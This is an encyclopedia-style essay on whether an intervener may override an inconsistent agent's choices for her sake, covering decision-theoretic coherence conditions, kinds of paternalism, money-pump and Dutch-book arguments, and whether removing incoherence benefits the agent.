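# Overriding an Inconsistent Agent's Choices for the Sake of Its Coherence

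## What is it to override someone in order to make them consistent?

To override an agent is to bring about an outcome other than the one it chose, without its consent, by force, blocking or deception. One agent, the intervener, may consider doing this because it sees an inconsistency in another's preferences or beliefs. Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and preferences bear on what it is rational for the agent to do. Much of it concerns coherence, which preferences and degrees of belief have when they satisfy certain formal conditions. People often violate these conditions, and a trading partner who notices can sometimes lead them into a guaranteed loss through deals they accept one at a time. Overriding people because they are inconsistent also raises questions in the ethics of paternalism, a separate field that concerns interference with people for their own good.

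### Preferences, degrees of belief and the conditions on them

A person prefers one option to another when she judges it more desirable or more worth choosing. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson use the word this way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). They contrast it with revealed preference theory, popular among economists, on which preferences merely represent what a person chooses or is disposed to choose. The difference matters to an intervener, who sees a person's choices but has to infer her judgements. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident a person is that something is true. Choices are evidence of credences too. Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads is more likely.

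Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the person either prefers one or considers them equally good. A donor might have to choose between a charity that would teach two more people to read and one that would help two more people live to sixty. If she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good, her preferences are incomplete. Many philosophers doubt that this makes her irrational. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that she could fill the gaps without breaking any other condition.

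Preferences are transitive if a person who considers B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also considers C at least as good as A. Suppose a buyer compares each pair of cars by whichever difference strikes her most. She prefers B to A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it is more beautiful, so her preferences form a circle. Larry Temkin has argued that when different features are salient in different comparisons, there may be no reason to expect transitivity. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means. He thinks that if the choice on offer changes how the buyer sees a car, the description of the car should include that change, which removes the circle.

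Independence concerns risky options. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with probability p and otherwise C should be at least as good as one that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should therefore prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. Many people violate this seemingly innocuous condition in a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. In each choice, the outcome depends on one ticket drawn at random from a hundred.

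| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky option | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice, safe option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, risky option | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, safer option | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. Yet within each choice the last column is the same for both options, and without that column the two choices are identical. People who choose this way can explain that in the first choice they would be risking a certain gain, while in the second they might win nothing either way. Many decision theorists accept that this pattern is a violation but still hesitate to call these people irrational.

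The probability axioms require that no credence fall below 0, that a certainty get 1, and that the credence that one of two incompatible things will happen equal the sum of the credences in each. So a person's credences in rain tomorrow and in no rain tomorrow must add up to 1. If she has 0.61 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, they add up to 1.01 and she is incoherent.

The conditions on preference yield expected utility theory once one more is added, continuity. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent if and only if they rank each lottery by the sum of p × u over its possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's probability and u is some utility function. Suppose a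 traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The theorem doesn't restrict which cities she may like. An ideal agent has fully coherent preferences and beliefs and no limits on its reasoning, so every human being is a non-ideal agent.

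### Coherence and information

An agent can be coherent and still be badly mistaken. In a review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*, Way (2022) describes two kinds of rationality that philosophers distinguish. A person is substantively rational when she responds correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what her evidence supports. She is structurally rational, or coherent, when her attitudes "fit together right". Neither kind requires being well informed, since a person can respond correctly to poor evidence.

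Benjamin Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) retells a case of Broome's. Lois has a piece of fish in front of her and does not know that it contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois is not irrational if she eats it. An ideal agent with her evidence would eat it too.

Credences can also be reasonable individually but incoherent together. The evidence about tomorrow's weather might support credences of 0.6 and 0.61 in rain equally well, and so support either 0.4 or 0.39 for a dry day. A forecaster with all of that evidence who settles on 0.61 for rain and 0.4 for a dry day has two reasonable credences, but they are incoherent because they add up to 1.01.

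Ignorance and incoherence give an intervener different grounds for overriding someone. Somebody who knocks the fork out of Lois's hand relies on a fact that she lacks and would presumably act on if she had it. Somebody who wants to correct the forecaster has no such fact to supply. He can show her that her two numbers clash, but the clash does not settle which one she should change. Kiesewetter and Worsnip make a similar point about Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist can agree that Ravi is inconsistent but disagree about which of his beliefs is sound. An inconsistency is easier to detect than an ordinary error, because an observer doesn't need to know Ravi's circumstances to see it, but it is less of a guide to what he should think instead.

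### Paternalism and its kinds

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y when X's act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X does it without Y's consent, and X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

Each condition has its hard cases. Threats and lies clearly interfere, and so does withholding information that a person has a right to have. It is less clear that a wife interferes with her husband's liberty when she hides her own sleeping pills because he may be suicidal. The consent condition does not require Y to object, since Y may not know what X is doing. The word "only" makes it hard to classify interference that has mixed motives. *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012) gives the example of a ban on drunk driving, which protects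 both drunk drivers and everyone else on the road. In such cases, some philosophers call a reason for interfering "paternalistic" rather than the interference as a whole.

On most accounts, paternalism requires the intervener to believe that the person will benefit, but she need not actually benefit. An intervener who makes someone consistent because he falsely believes it will help her is still a paternalist. If he does it only because he dislikes inconsistent preferences, he is overriding her, but not paternalistically.

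A means paternalist corrects how a person pursues her ends, while an ends paternalist replaces the ends themselves. Dworkin gives the example of a man about to jump out of a window. A means paternalist may hold him back if he is jumping because he believes he will float gently to the ground, but only an ends paternalist may do so if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Similarly, a means paternalist may require people to wear seat belts if they actually prefer safety to convenience.

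Inconsistency fits this division badly. The car buyer has made no mistake about speed, safety or beauty, and her circle of preferences is a fact about what she wants. But an intervener who breaks the circle can claim to be serving only her wants. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) calls this kind of interference "internal", meaning that the standard that shows a person to be mistaken comes from her own values, as she would hold them with more imagination or more coherence. He describes a Jehovah's Witness who says that he most values obeying God's will, even if it kills him, but also says that he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. Ben-Moshe takes the clash as a first reason to doubt that a refusal of blood is fully the patient's own choice. He concedes that this looks like interference with ends, but thinks that its justification resembles that of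 means paternalism. The example supports intervention less than it may seem to, because the patient would become just as coherent by ranking the graduation below God's will, and the doctor would then have no ground left for the transfusion.

Soft paternalism is limited to interfering with choices that are not voluntary enough to count as the person's own, while hard paternalism extends to voluntary choices. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill would seize him and turn him back, since the man does not want to fall into the river. A soft paternalist would then have to let him go if he turned out to know the bridge was unsafe and to want to cross it anyway.

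Writers use these terms differently. Begon notes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that some use "soft" and "hard" for the division between means and ends, which others call weak and strong, or loose and strict. Grill adds that economists often say "soft" when they mean mild. Both means and ends paternalism can be soft or hard. For example, forcing a seat belt on a calm, informed driver who values safety but can't be bothered to wear one is hard means paternalism.

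It is difficult to say whether an incoherent choice is voluntary enough to be the person's own. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose account of soft paternalism is the most influential, treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. In Begon's summary, the factors he thought reduce it include coercion, ignorance of the relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning and lack of careful thought. Ignorance and bad reasoning are separate items, so Lois and the forecaster fall short of full voluntariness in different ways. Advocates of paternalism in behavioural public policy appeal to four supposed limits of human reasoning, which Oliver (2023) lists as limits in imagination, willpower, objectivity and technical ability. Oliver concludes that they do not justify paternalistic intervention. Grill warns that an observer who classes a choice as involuntary merely because its results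 look bad is imposing his own standard of what is reasonable.

### Four ways to intervene

Suppose a dealer charges the car buyer a fee for each exchange as she moves from A to B to C and back to A. Her brother wants to spare her the fees. He can argue with her, which Mill did not count as interference. Otherwise he has four options.

He can block one choice, for instance by hiding her chequebook before the last exchange, and leave her to choose among what remains. Or he can replace her choice with another by signing for car B in her name. Grill calls the first restriction of choice and the second substitution of judgement. A doctor who transfuses an unconscious Jehovah's Witness decides in the patient's place without removing any option the patient is considering.

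The brother can also change her underlying preferences. Suppose he tells her a lie about car A that makes her stop liking its looks. From then on she prefers C to both of the others and keeps it. Nobody overrides her when she chooses, because she gets the car she wants, but her brother interfered earlier by lying to her.

Finally, he can leave his sister alone and stop the dealer. Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this impure paternalism and compares it to a ban on making cigarettes, which restrains manufacturers for the sake of smokers. It differs from stopping a robbery because the smoker, like the car buyer, consents to the deal. The protected person also loses something, because she can no longer make a bargain she wanted.

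Only the lie makes the buyer consistent. If her brother hides the chequebook, signs for car B or stops the dealer, he saves her money, but her preferences remain circular. Someone who justifies intervening by citing her inconsistency may therefore have no plan to correct it.

### A son, his mother and two beers

These distinctions all apply in the following case. A son and his mother have a flight in two hours and must leave for the airport now. He recently drank two beers and believes they will hardly affect his driving, if at all. He knows that if his mother finds out, she will refuse to get into the car until he is completely sober, as she has done before. She cannot drive and there is no other transport, so they would miss the flight. He considers not telling her about the beers.

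A close relative died in a drunk-driving accident several years ago, and the son thinks his mother has overreacted to drinking and driving ever since. Once, he warned her that he was short of sleep and might drive less well, and she was willing to ride with him. Another time, she refused to ride with him after he had drunk a single cocktail, which he says barely affected him. He concludes from these two occasions that her preferences are intransitive.

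Her choices on the two occasions do not establish that she is inconsistent. On the first she ranked a ride with a tired driver above no ride, and on the second she ranked no ride above a ride after a cocktail. That order is transitive. It would become a circle only if she also ranked the ride after a cocktail at least as high as the ride with a tired driver, and her son has supplied that comparison from his own estimate of the risks. If she cares only about safety and shares his estimate, she is inconsistent. If she thinks drink is more dangerous than he does, she may be coherent, whether or not she is right about the danger. And if, since the death, she minds being driven by someone who has been drinking whatever the odds of a crash, then a ride after a cocktail is a different kind of option for her, as Broome's reply to Temkin would allow, and her son disagrees with her ends.

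By staying silent, he would withhold information that she arguably has a right to, and she cannot consent to a silence she does not know about. He also wants to catch the plane, which may bias his judgement of her rationality and of his own fitness to drive. He knows more than she does about the beers, but only as long as he does not tell her about them.

In a variant of the case, the mother is not flying. The son has promised to drive her back to her retirement home before his own flight, and he would hide the beers to keep the promise and still catch the plane. Because he would be acting only for his own benefit, he could not call this paternalism. Even if he were right about her preferences, he would be overriding a refusal he knows she would give.

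## What do money pumps and Dutch books prove about an inconsistent agent?

A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable by an agent's preferences but together leave her with a sure and needless loss. The car buyer who pays a fee for each exchange and ends up with the car she started with is the victim of one. Someone with incoherent credences, or degrees of belief, is similarly vulnerable to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by her credences but together lose money whatever happens. An intervener who wants to override such a person can point to the loss as proof that something has gone wrong, but philosophers disagree about what it proves.

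### Three trades and two bets

Suppose a diner likes pineapple pizza better than mushroom, onion better than pineapple, and mushroom better than onion. A waiter is about to give her a slice of mushroom. He offers her pineapple instead for one cent, and she pays. Before she takes it, he offers to swap the pineapple for onion at no charge, and she agrees. Then he offers to swap the onion for mushroom, also at no charge, and she agrees again. She now has the mushroom slice she would have got anyway and one cent less.

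Each swap gave her something she preferred to what she had. She still ended up worse off by her own standards, because she would rather have the mushroom slice and the cent than the mushroom slice alone. The size of the loss does not matter. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs a version that costs the victim over a million dollars, but he agrees that paying any amount for what she could have kept for free is enough for the argument.

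In the earliest money pump, from 1955, a dean offers a recruit three contracts. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each carries more prestige for slightly less money. None of these preferences is foolish by itself, but together they let the dean take a $20 bribe for each change of contract. After three changes, she has her original offer and is $60 poorer.

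Suppose a gambler has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is therefore worth 60 cents to her, and so is one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If her credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead. If each were 0.4, she would sell him the pair for 80 cents and later have to pay out $1. The forecaster whose credences add up to 1.01 would lose a cent on the pair.

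The gambler can escape if the bookmaker offers both tickets at once. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), follows the philosopher Frederic Schick in noting that someone who finds each bet fair can still add up the prices and refuse the pair. He thinks nobody with a little logical insight would buy both together, and that something would be deeply wrong with the gambler if she did. But refusing does not make her credences coherent, because she still thinks each ticket is worth 60 cents.

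### A diner who looks ahead

A series of offers is harder to refuse as a package when the offers come one at a time. The diner lost her cent partly because she treated each offer as if it were the last. Losing to someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that you are irrational, so both Rabinowicz and Gustafsson require that the victim know the whole series in advance. Many philosophers thought this requirement made the money pump fail, because a diner who sees where the offers lead can stop before she ends up back where she started.

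She can work out where to stop by backward induction, which means deciding what she would choose at the last offer and taking that as given when she considers the one before. If she reaches the third offer, she will swap onion for mushroom. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with mushroom, while refusing it means keeping the pineapple. She prefers the pineapple, so she will refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between keeping the mushroom and paying a cent for pineapple, and she accepts it. She ends up with a slice she was happy to pay for and avoids the money pump.

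In 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even against someone who reasons like this. It has three rounds, and if the diner refuses an offer, the dealer repeats it in the next round. A refusal no longer ends the dealing, so what the diner gets depends only on how many times she accepts.

| Offers accepted | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Mushroom |
| One | Pineapple, one cent poorer |
| Two | Onion, one cent poorer |
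| Three | Mushroom, one cent poorer |

She prefers each row to the one above it. In the third and last round she will accept whatever the waiter offers, since that moves her down a row. In the second round she knows she will accept in the third, so she accepts, because she will then finish one row lower than if she refused. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so she accepts all three offers and pays a cent for a slice she could have kept by refusing three times. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for a circle of any length and for any number of times round it.

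This reasoning assumes that the diner would choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. To decide what to do in the first round, she has to predict what she would do after refusing an offer, but by the same reasoning, refusing would have been irrational. It is not clear why she should trust herself to choose rationally after that. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this assumption implausible and present a pump that does without it.

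In their pump, the waiter first offers to go away, leaving the diner her mushroom slice, if she pays him a cent. If she refuses, he offers to swap the mushroom for onion, and if she refuses that too, for pineapple. Accepting any offer ends the exchange. She would accept the pineapple at the last offer, so at the second she is choosing between onion and pineapple, and would take the onion. At the first she is therefore choosing between onion and a mushroom slice that costs her a cent. She prefers mushroom to onion even at that price, so she pays a cent to keep what she already has.

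She only needs to assume that she will stay rational as long as she has made no irrational choice. Suppose she could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. She would then take the pineapple, so refusing the onion would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that she could rationally reach the second offer leads to a similar contradiction, so she has to pay at the first.

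She may seem to have done nothing wrong in paying, since she would otherwise have ended up with onion, and Gustafsson agrees that her payment looks rational given her preferences. He criticizes the structure of those preferences, because it prevents her from refusing every offer and keeping the mushroom for free.

### Preferences with gaps

Gustafsson thinks money pumps establish completeness, transitivity and independence, three of the conditions behind expected utility theory. He supports a fourth, continuity, with an argument that is almost a money pump. Completeness is harder to establish this way, because a person who merely has a gap in her preferences has no cycle of preferences for a dealer to exploit.

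The donor has a gap in her preferences between the reading charity and the longevity charity, and a dollar either way does not make her prefer one to the other. She has pledged her gift to the reading charity. A broker offers to move the pledge to the longevity charity for free, and then to move it back for a dollar. Neither move gives her something she likes less than what she has at that point, but if she accepts both, she ends up with her original pledge and one dollar less.

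This is a single-souring pump, because the option she gave up comes back slightly worse. In a single-sweetening pump, the option comes back slightly better, as when the broker offers to move the pledge to the longevity charity and then, if she wants, to move it back and give her a dollar. A donor who exchanges only for things she strictly prefers is safe from the first broker, but she will turn down the second broker's offer and miss the dollar.

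Neither pump is as strong as the diner's. The first does not force the donor to lose anything, because she may just as well leave her money with the longevity charity. In the second, she pays nothing and only misses a gain, and Gustafsson denies that forgoing a sure gain is generally a sign of irrationality. He imagines an endless series of offers, each adding to the victim's money, but she must return it all and pay a penalty if she never stops accepting. Even a perfectly coherent agent would have to stop at some point, and she could always have gained more by stopping later.

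Gustafsson therefore designs a pump that does force the donor to pay. The broker first offers to leave her pledge alone for $1. If she refuses, he offers to leave it alone for $2. If she refuses again, he offers to move it to the longevity charity for nothing. If she refuses that too, she can either keep the pledge where it is for free or pay him $1 to move it.

At this last step she might pay, since she does not prefer the reading charity to the longevity charity minus a dollar. If she refused the free move, she would risk paying for the same move later, with no chance of getting something she prefers. Gustafsson argues that she should take the free move. Her choice at the $2 offer is then between the reading charity at a cost of $2 and the longevity charity for free, and she might take either. So if she refuses to pay $1 at the start, she might end up paying $2, and she cannot end up with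 anything she prefers to having paid $1. She therefore pays the dollar as a precaution, although she could have kept her pledge for nothing.

The Caprice Rule protects the donor from all three pumps. The name comes from Brian Weatherson, who used it for a similar rule about decisions with more than one probability function. Suppose the donor has several complete rankings of the options and prefers one option to another only when the rankings agree. Under the rule, she rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that ranks at least as high on every ranking and higher on at least one. She may choose any of the remaining sequences. Keeping the pledge for free is better than paying a dollar to keep it, so she never pays. With the broker who adds a dollar, moving the pledge and moving it back is better than leaving it alone, so she makes the first move, and after that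 she may move it back or leave it where it is. She never ends up with a result worse than another she could have had, and she still has no preference between the charities.

One objection to the rule is that brokers seldom announce their offers in advance. If the donor is uncertain about what comes next, she can treat each choice as a lottery over the offers she might get and how she would respond to them. She may sometimes miss a dollar she did not know about, but so might a coherent agent with the same information.

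Gustafsson has a more fundamental objection to a closely related rule. In his pump, the donor who has refused the free move must not pay a dollar for it at the last step, and her only reason is that she could have had it for free earlier. He holds that a choice should depend only on the options still available, and the free move no longer is. By that standard, it would not be irrational for her to pay, or to refuse, since she does not prefer the longevity charity minus a dollar to the reading charity. A donor who reliably refuses loses nothing and never acts against a preference, so an intervener has no loss to prevent, even if Gustafsson is right that rationality requires completeness.

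### Sticking to a plan

The diner has fewer options than the donor, because she can escape the persistent waiter only by refusing, at some point, a slice that she prefers. The philosopher Ned McClennen argued that she can do this by being resolute. A resolute agent considers every result the offers could lead to, chooses one, and follows the plan that leads there. So the diner could plan to refuse three times and then carry out that plan.

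She can only do this if she is able to choose a result, but for every slice there is another she likes more. Rabinowicz calls a circle of preferences benign if the person can still choose when offered all the options at once, and vicious if she cannot. A diner whose preferences form a vicious circle would have no plan to stick to.

Suppose she does have a plan. She still has to refuse the pineapple when the waiter offers it for a cent, and Gustafsson asks how she can. If she prefers the pineapple at that moment, she is choosing against her own preference, which he considers irrational. If adopting the plan has made her prefer the mushroom, she has escaped the pump by giving up her circular preferences, which he considers a victory for the argument. If the plan has made her unable to accept, like Odysseus tied to the mast, she has used an extra option that was not in the original series of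 offers.

Rabinowicz is more sympathetic. He thinks people can, to varying degrees, influence their later choices by making commitments, and that a person who expects to keep a resolution may reasonably count on it. But he considers this ability desirable but not rationally required. Someone who lacks it can still decide rationally at each moment. On his view, the diner who gives in to the waiter may just lack self-control. If she has enough self-control to refuse three times, she keeps her cent without anyone's help, however her preferences should be judged.

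### Describing the outcomes more finely

Another defence of the diner changes what her preferences are about. She prefers mushroom to onion, but she might also prefer onion to a mushroom slice that she has paid for when she could have had it for free. If so, she will not pay the waiter to go away, and the pump fails. Broome's answer to Temkin about the cars is of this kind.

Sometimes the finer description is clearly the right one. Someone who likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays might pay a dollar to swap shirts every Saturday and another dollar to swap back every Monday. Each payment gets her the shirt she wants for that day, so she is not being money-pumped, though an observer who had only a list of her payments would think she was.

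Gustafsson points out that if any difference were enough to make two outcomes distinct, every sequence of choices would be compatible with coherence. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them, and otherwise as different.

Gustafsson applies this to Broome's example of a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The man would be a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not if his only alternative was Rome. Gustafsson accepts that the man may care about cowardice, so staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one are different options, and his preferences are circular only if they still run in a circle once cowardice is taken into account. Gustafsson does not accept that the diner may care, for its own sake,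 about having been money-pumped. Once the chance to keep the mushroom for free has gone, it is a sunk cost and gives her no reason to choose a slice she likes less.

Gustafsson acknowledges a drawback to this reply. A purely formal theory of coherence would leave each person free to like and dislike anything. His version includes a judgement about what people may rationally care about, and the charge of inconsistency is only as secure as that judgement. If the mother of the son who drank two beers objects to drinking drivers as such, Gustafsson has to show that this concern is irrational before he can call her inconsistent.

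### What a sure loss reveals

Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation she happens to be in, and he notes that the philosopher David Christensen makes a similar point about Dutch books. Gustafsson therefore rejects the view that the loss itself is what is wrong with being incoherent. On that view, incoherence would be like leaving the front door unlocked, which is a mistake only where there are burglars. He does not claim that people are likely to meet a money pump, or that coherent preferences are useful.

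On this reading the loss is a symptom of the inconsistency. One of the gambler's two tickets is certain to pay, so the pair is worth exactly a dollar, but when she prices them separately she gets $1.20. She has put two different values on the same thing, and would have done so even if she had never met a bookmaker. An intervener who relies on this reading has to accept that preventing the loss would not remove the fault, and that someone with the same fault whom nobody exploits has no loss for him to prevent.

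A sure loss can also occur where nobody is at fault. Rabinowicz takes from Christensen the case of a married couple who share their money but decide separately how to spend it. A bookmaker can exploit them together as soon as one mistrusts the other's credences. Suppose the wife has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in a dry day, and the husband has the reverse, so both are coherent. The bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and him a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Each pays 60 cents, which is a fair price given their own credences. Together they spend $1.20 and get back $1, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

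A couple can lose money on the diner's three pizza trades even if neither spouse has circular preferences. Suppose the wife prefers pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, while the husband prefers onion to pineapple. For a cent each time, the waiter lets her trade mushroom for pineapple, him trade the pineapple for onion, and her trade the onion for mushroom. Making the household consistent would require overriding someone whose own preferences are consistent.

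Rabinowicz thinks that one person at different times can resemble such a couple. Suppose a woman has grounds to fear that somebody will brainwash her into doubting a hypothesis for which there is good evidence. She thinks there is a 1/5 probability that this will happen and lower her credence in the hypothesis to 1/2. She now thinks the right credence in that case will be 3/4. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for $1 that pays $5 if her credence falls to 1/2. He also sells her a ticket for $15 that pays $20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if her credence does not fall. Both prices are fair by her present credences. If her credence does fall, he buys back the second ticket for $10, which will then seem fair to her.

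If her credence does not fall, she loses the $1 she paid for the first ticket. If it does, she makes $4 on the first ticket and loses $5 on the second. She is $1 poorer either way, even though it is reasonable for her to distrust what she will believe after a brainwashing. Refusing the first two tickets would not protect her if the bookmaker will make the later offer anyway, because she would then sell him a ticket for $10 that she now thinks is worth $15.

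These cases do not clear the diner of irrationality. The husband and wife disagree, and the woman's credences change, but the diner has the same preferences from the first offer to the last. Gustafsson argues that a person with stable preferences who knows what she has already chosen ought to be able to coordinate with herself. Rabinowicz grants that one can resist the analogy on these grounds.

His other reason for doubt is that circular preferences can have good grounds. He borrows Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. A buyer can see that the second box has a nicer blue than the first, the third has a nicer green than the second, and the first has a nicer red than the third. In each pair of boxes, the other two colours differ too little for her to see. She therefore has a good reason for each preference and no reason against it,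 yet her preferences form a circle. Rabinowicz thinks these reasons have to be weighed against the fact that a dealer could exploit her, whereas Gustafsson thinks that exploitability settles the matter. So the diner's lost cent proves that her preferences are irrational only if no grounds for holding them could outweigh it, and that is a further claim about rationality.

### From a sure loss to interference

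Even if Gustafsson is right that the diner's preferences are irrational, it does not follow that any particular choice of hers was the mistake. If the waiter makes the original three offers, an intervener who blocks any one of the trades can save her from paying for her own slice. If the dealing ends there, the results are as follows.

| Trade he blocks | What she is left with | Compared with what she began with | Compared with being pumped |
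|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom to pineapple | Mushroom, no money spent | The same | She likes it more |
| Pineapple to onion | Pineapple, one cent poorer | She likes it more | She likes it more |
| Onion to mushroom | Onion, one cent poorer | She likes it less | She likes it less |

If the intervener blocks the last trade, he stops the pump but leaves her with something she likes less than the result of the pump. The second trade seems the best one to block, and she would refuse it herself if she looked ahead, but only because the waiter started with mushroom. If he had started with pineapple and made the same offers in the same order, the second trade would have been from onion to mushroom, even though her preferences were the same. The trade she should refuse depends on where the dealing starts, so the pump does not single out any of her three preferences as mistaken. Whichever trade the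 intervener blocks, he also keeps her from a slice she prefers to the one she is left with.

He has only one payment to block in the pump where she pays the waiter a cent to go away. If he blocks it and the waiter carries on, she will trade her mushroom slice for onion, and she would rather have paid the cent. He could let her keep both the mushroom slice and the cent only by sending the waiter away, but then she would miss the pineapple, which she would have preferred.

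Blocking one of the gambler's tickets removes her sure loss but leaves her with a risky bet. Suppose the actual chance of rain is 0.3. If the intervener blocks the dry-day ticket, she has paid 60 cents for a ticket worth 30 cents on average. Her expected loss is 30 cents, which is more than the 20 cents she would have lost with both tickets. If he blocks the rain ticket instead, she has paid 60 cents for a ticket worth 70 cents. Blocking both would prevent any loss, but it would also deprive her of a good bet. To choose well, he needs to know something about the weather, and he cannot learn that from the fact that her credences add up to 1.2.

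The money-pump argument also does not give an intervener permission to act. Its premises concern what an agent may rationally prefer and choose. The only other person in it is the dealer, and Gustafsson does not assume that the dealer does anything wrong. To justify taking the pineapple out of the diner's hand, the intervener needs a separate premise about what people may do to one another, and he could accept every step of the argument without accepting such a premise.

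## Does removing an inconsistency leave the agent better off?

An intervener may still argue that he would be doing the agent a favour. His argument has four steps.

1. If an agent's preferences or credences are incoherent, a dealer can lead her into a sure loss.
2. The loss leaves her worse off by her own standards.
3. If she were coherent, no dealer could do this to her.
4. So anyone who makes her coherent makes her better off.

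The argument gives no reason to think that coherence would benefit an agent whom no dealer exploits, or one who, like Lois with her fish, only lacks information. To make an agent coherent, the intervener has to replace her preferences with a coherent set, which may change many choices that no dealer would ever have exploited. The claim that the loss is bad for her has also been surprisingly hard to defend, though it seems safer than the rest of the argument.

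### Apples and dollars

Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, questions in a footnote to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) whether an incoherent agent has any reason of its own to change. She sets the doubt aside there, but she has also developed it into a puzzle. The cent that the diner lost on her pizza trades could have bought something she likes, so losing it seems bad. But it also bought her a series of improvements by her own preferences. Grace asks why the diner should reform because of the loss and ignore the gains.

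Grace illustrates the puzzle with apples and dollars. Suppose a shopper is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She has four apples and no money. She sells two apples for $1 each and then buys one back for $2, which leaves her with three. If she does this again, she will have two. If she instead starts by selling one of her four apples for $2 and then buys two for $1 each, she will have five. She is indifferent to every one of these trades, so by her own valuations four apples are worth the same as two or five.

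On a graph of apples against dollars, each price gives a set of parallel lines connecting holdings she values equally. With only one price, she could trade along her line but never leave it. Because she has two, the lines cross, and she can reach any point on the graph through trades she doesn't mind. The problem spreads to other goods too. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is worth both one apple and two apples. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. Someone who implicitly values everything equally can say that becoming more coherent would be better, but she can just as well say that becoming less coherent would be better.

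Grace does not think people are like this. Slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and she allows that an incoherence might affect only some of a person's preferences. She also has the impression that people become more coherent over time, though that would not explain why they should.

### Why the loss still counts

The shopper would presumably rather have four apples than three. This preference and the trades that took her from four to three don't have equal standing, though the puzzle treats them as if they did, because no single value for an apple makes all the trades fair. Selling an apple for $1 is fair only if it is worth at most $1 to her, and buying one for $2 is fair only if it is worth at least $2. If an apple is worth $1 to her, she overpays by $1 when she buys one back. If it is worth $2, she loses $1 on each of the two she sells. If it is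 worth $1.50, she loses 50 cents on each of the three apples that change hands. In each case, her total loss is the value of one apple.

So whichever value she settles on, she has lost an apple through the trades. The diner has likewise wasted a cent, whichever of her three preferences she gives up. The shopper also wouldn't have to give up any sure gains to become coherent. If she valued an apple at $1.50, she would still sell one for $2 and buy two for $1 each, and she would refuse the reverse trades.

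This answer assumes she will go on wanting apples. She could also become coherent by no longer caring how many apples or dollars she has, since someone who is indifferent between all options violates none of the conditions on preference. No dealer could then make her worse off by her own standards, but few people would say she had benefited. Removing the inconsistency helps her only if she keeps the preferences that made the loss bad.

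Grace's 2021 essay on AI systems suggests a similar answer. She imagines a program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays an extra dollar for classes he cannot attend. Grace argues that if the program prefers having money to giving it away for nothing, that preference gives it a reason to change how it chooses.

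She adds that this depends on what the program actually prefers, which its purchases may not reveal. She compares the situation to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying their conversation, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The two cars look the same to an observer, but only the second couple would gain anything if he decided for them.

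Grace also argues that incoherence is wasteful even without a dealer. A company that rotates between three chief executives who disagree about everything might try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. It would get further under any one of them. A person with conflicting preferences may undo her own work in the same way. But being more effective is good for her only if what she pursues is good for her. Someone who wavers between heavy drinking and sobriety would become more consistent by drinking heavily every day.

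### What a dealer could take from shoppers

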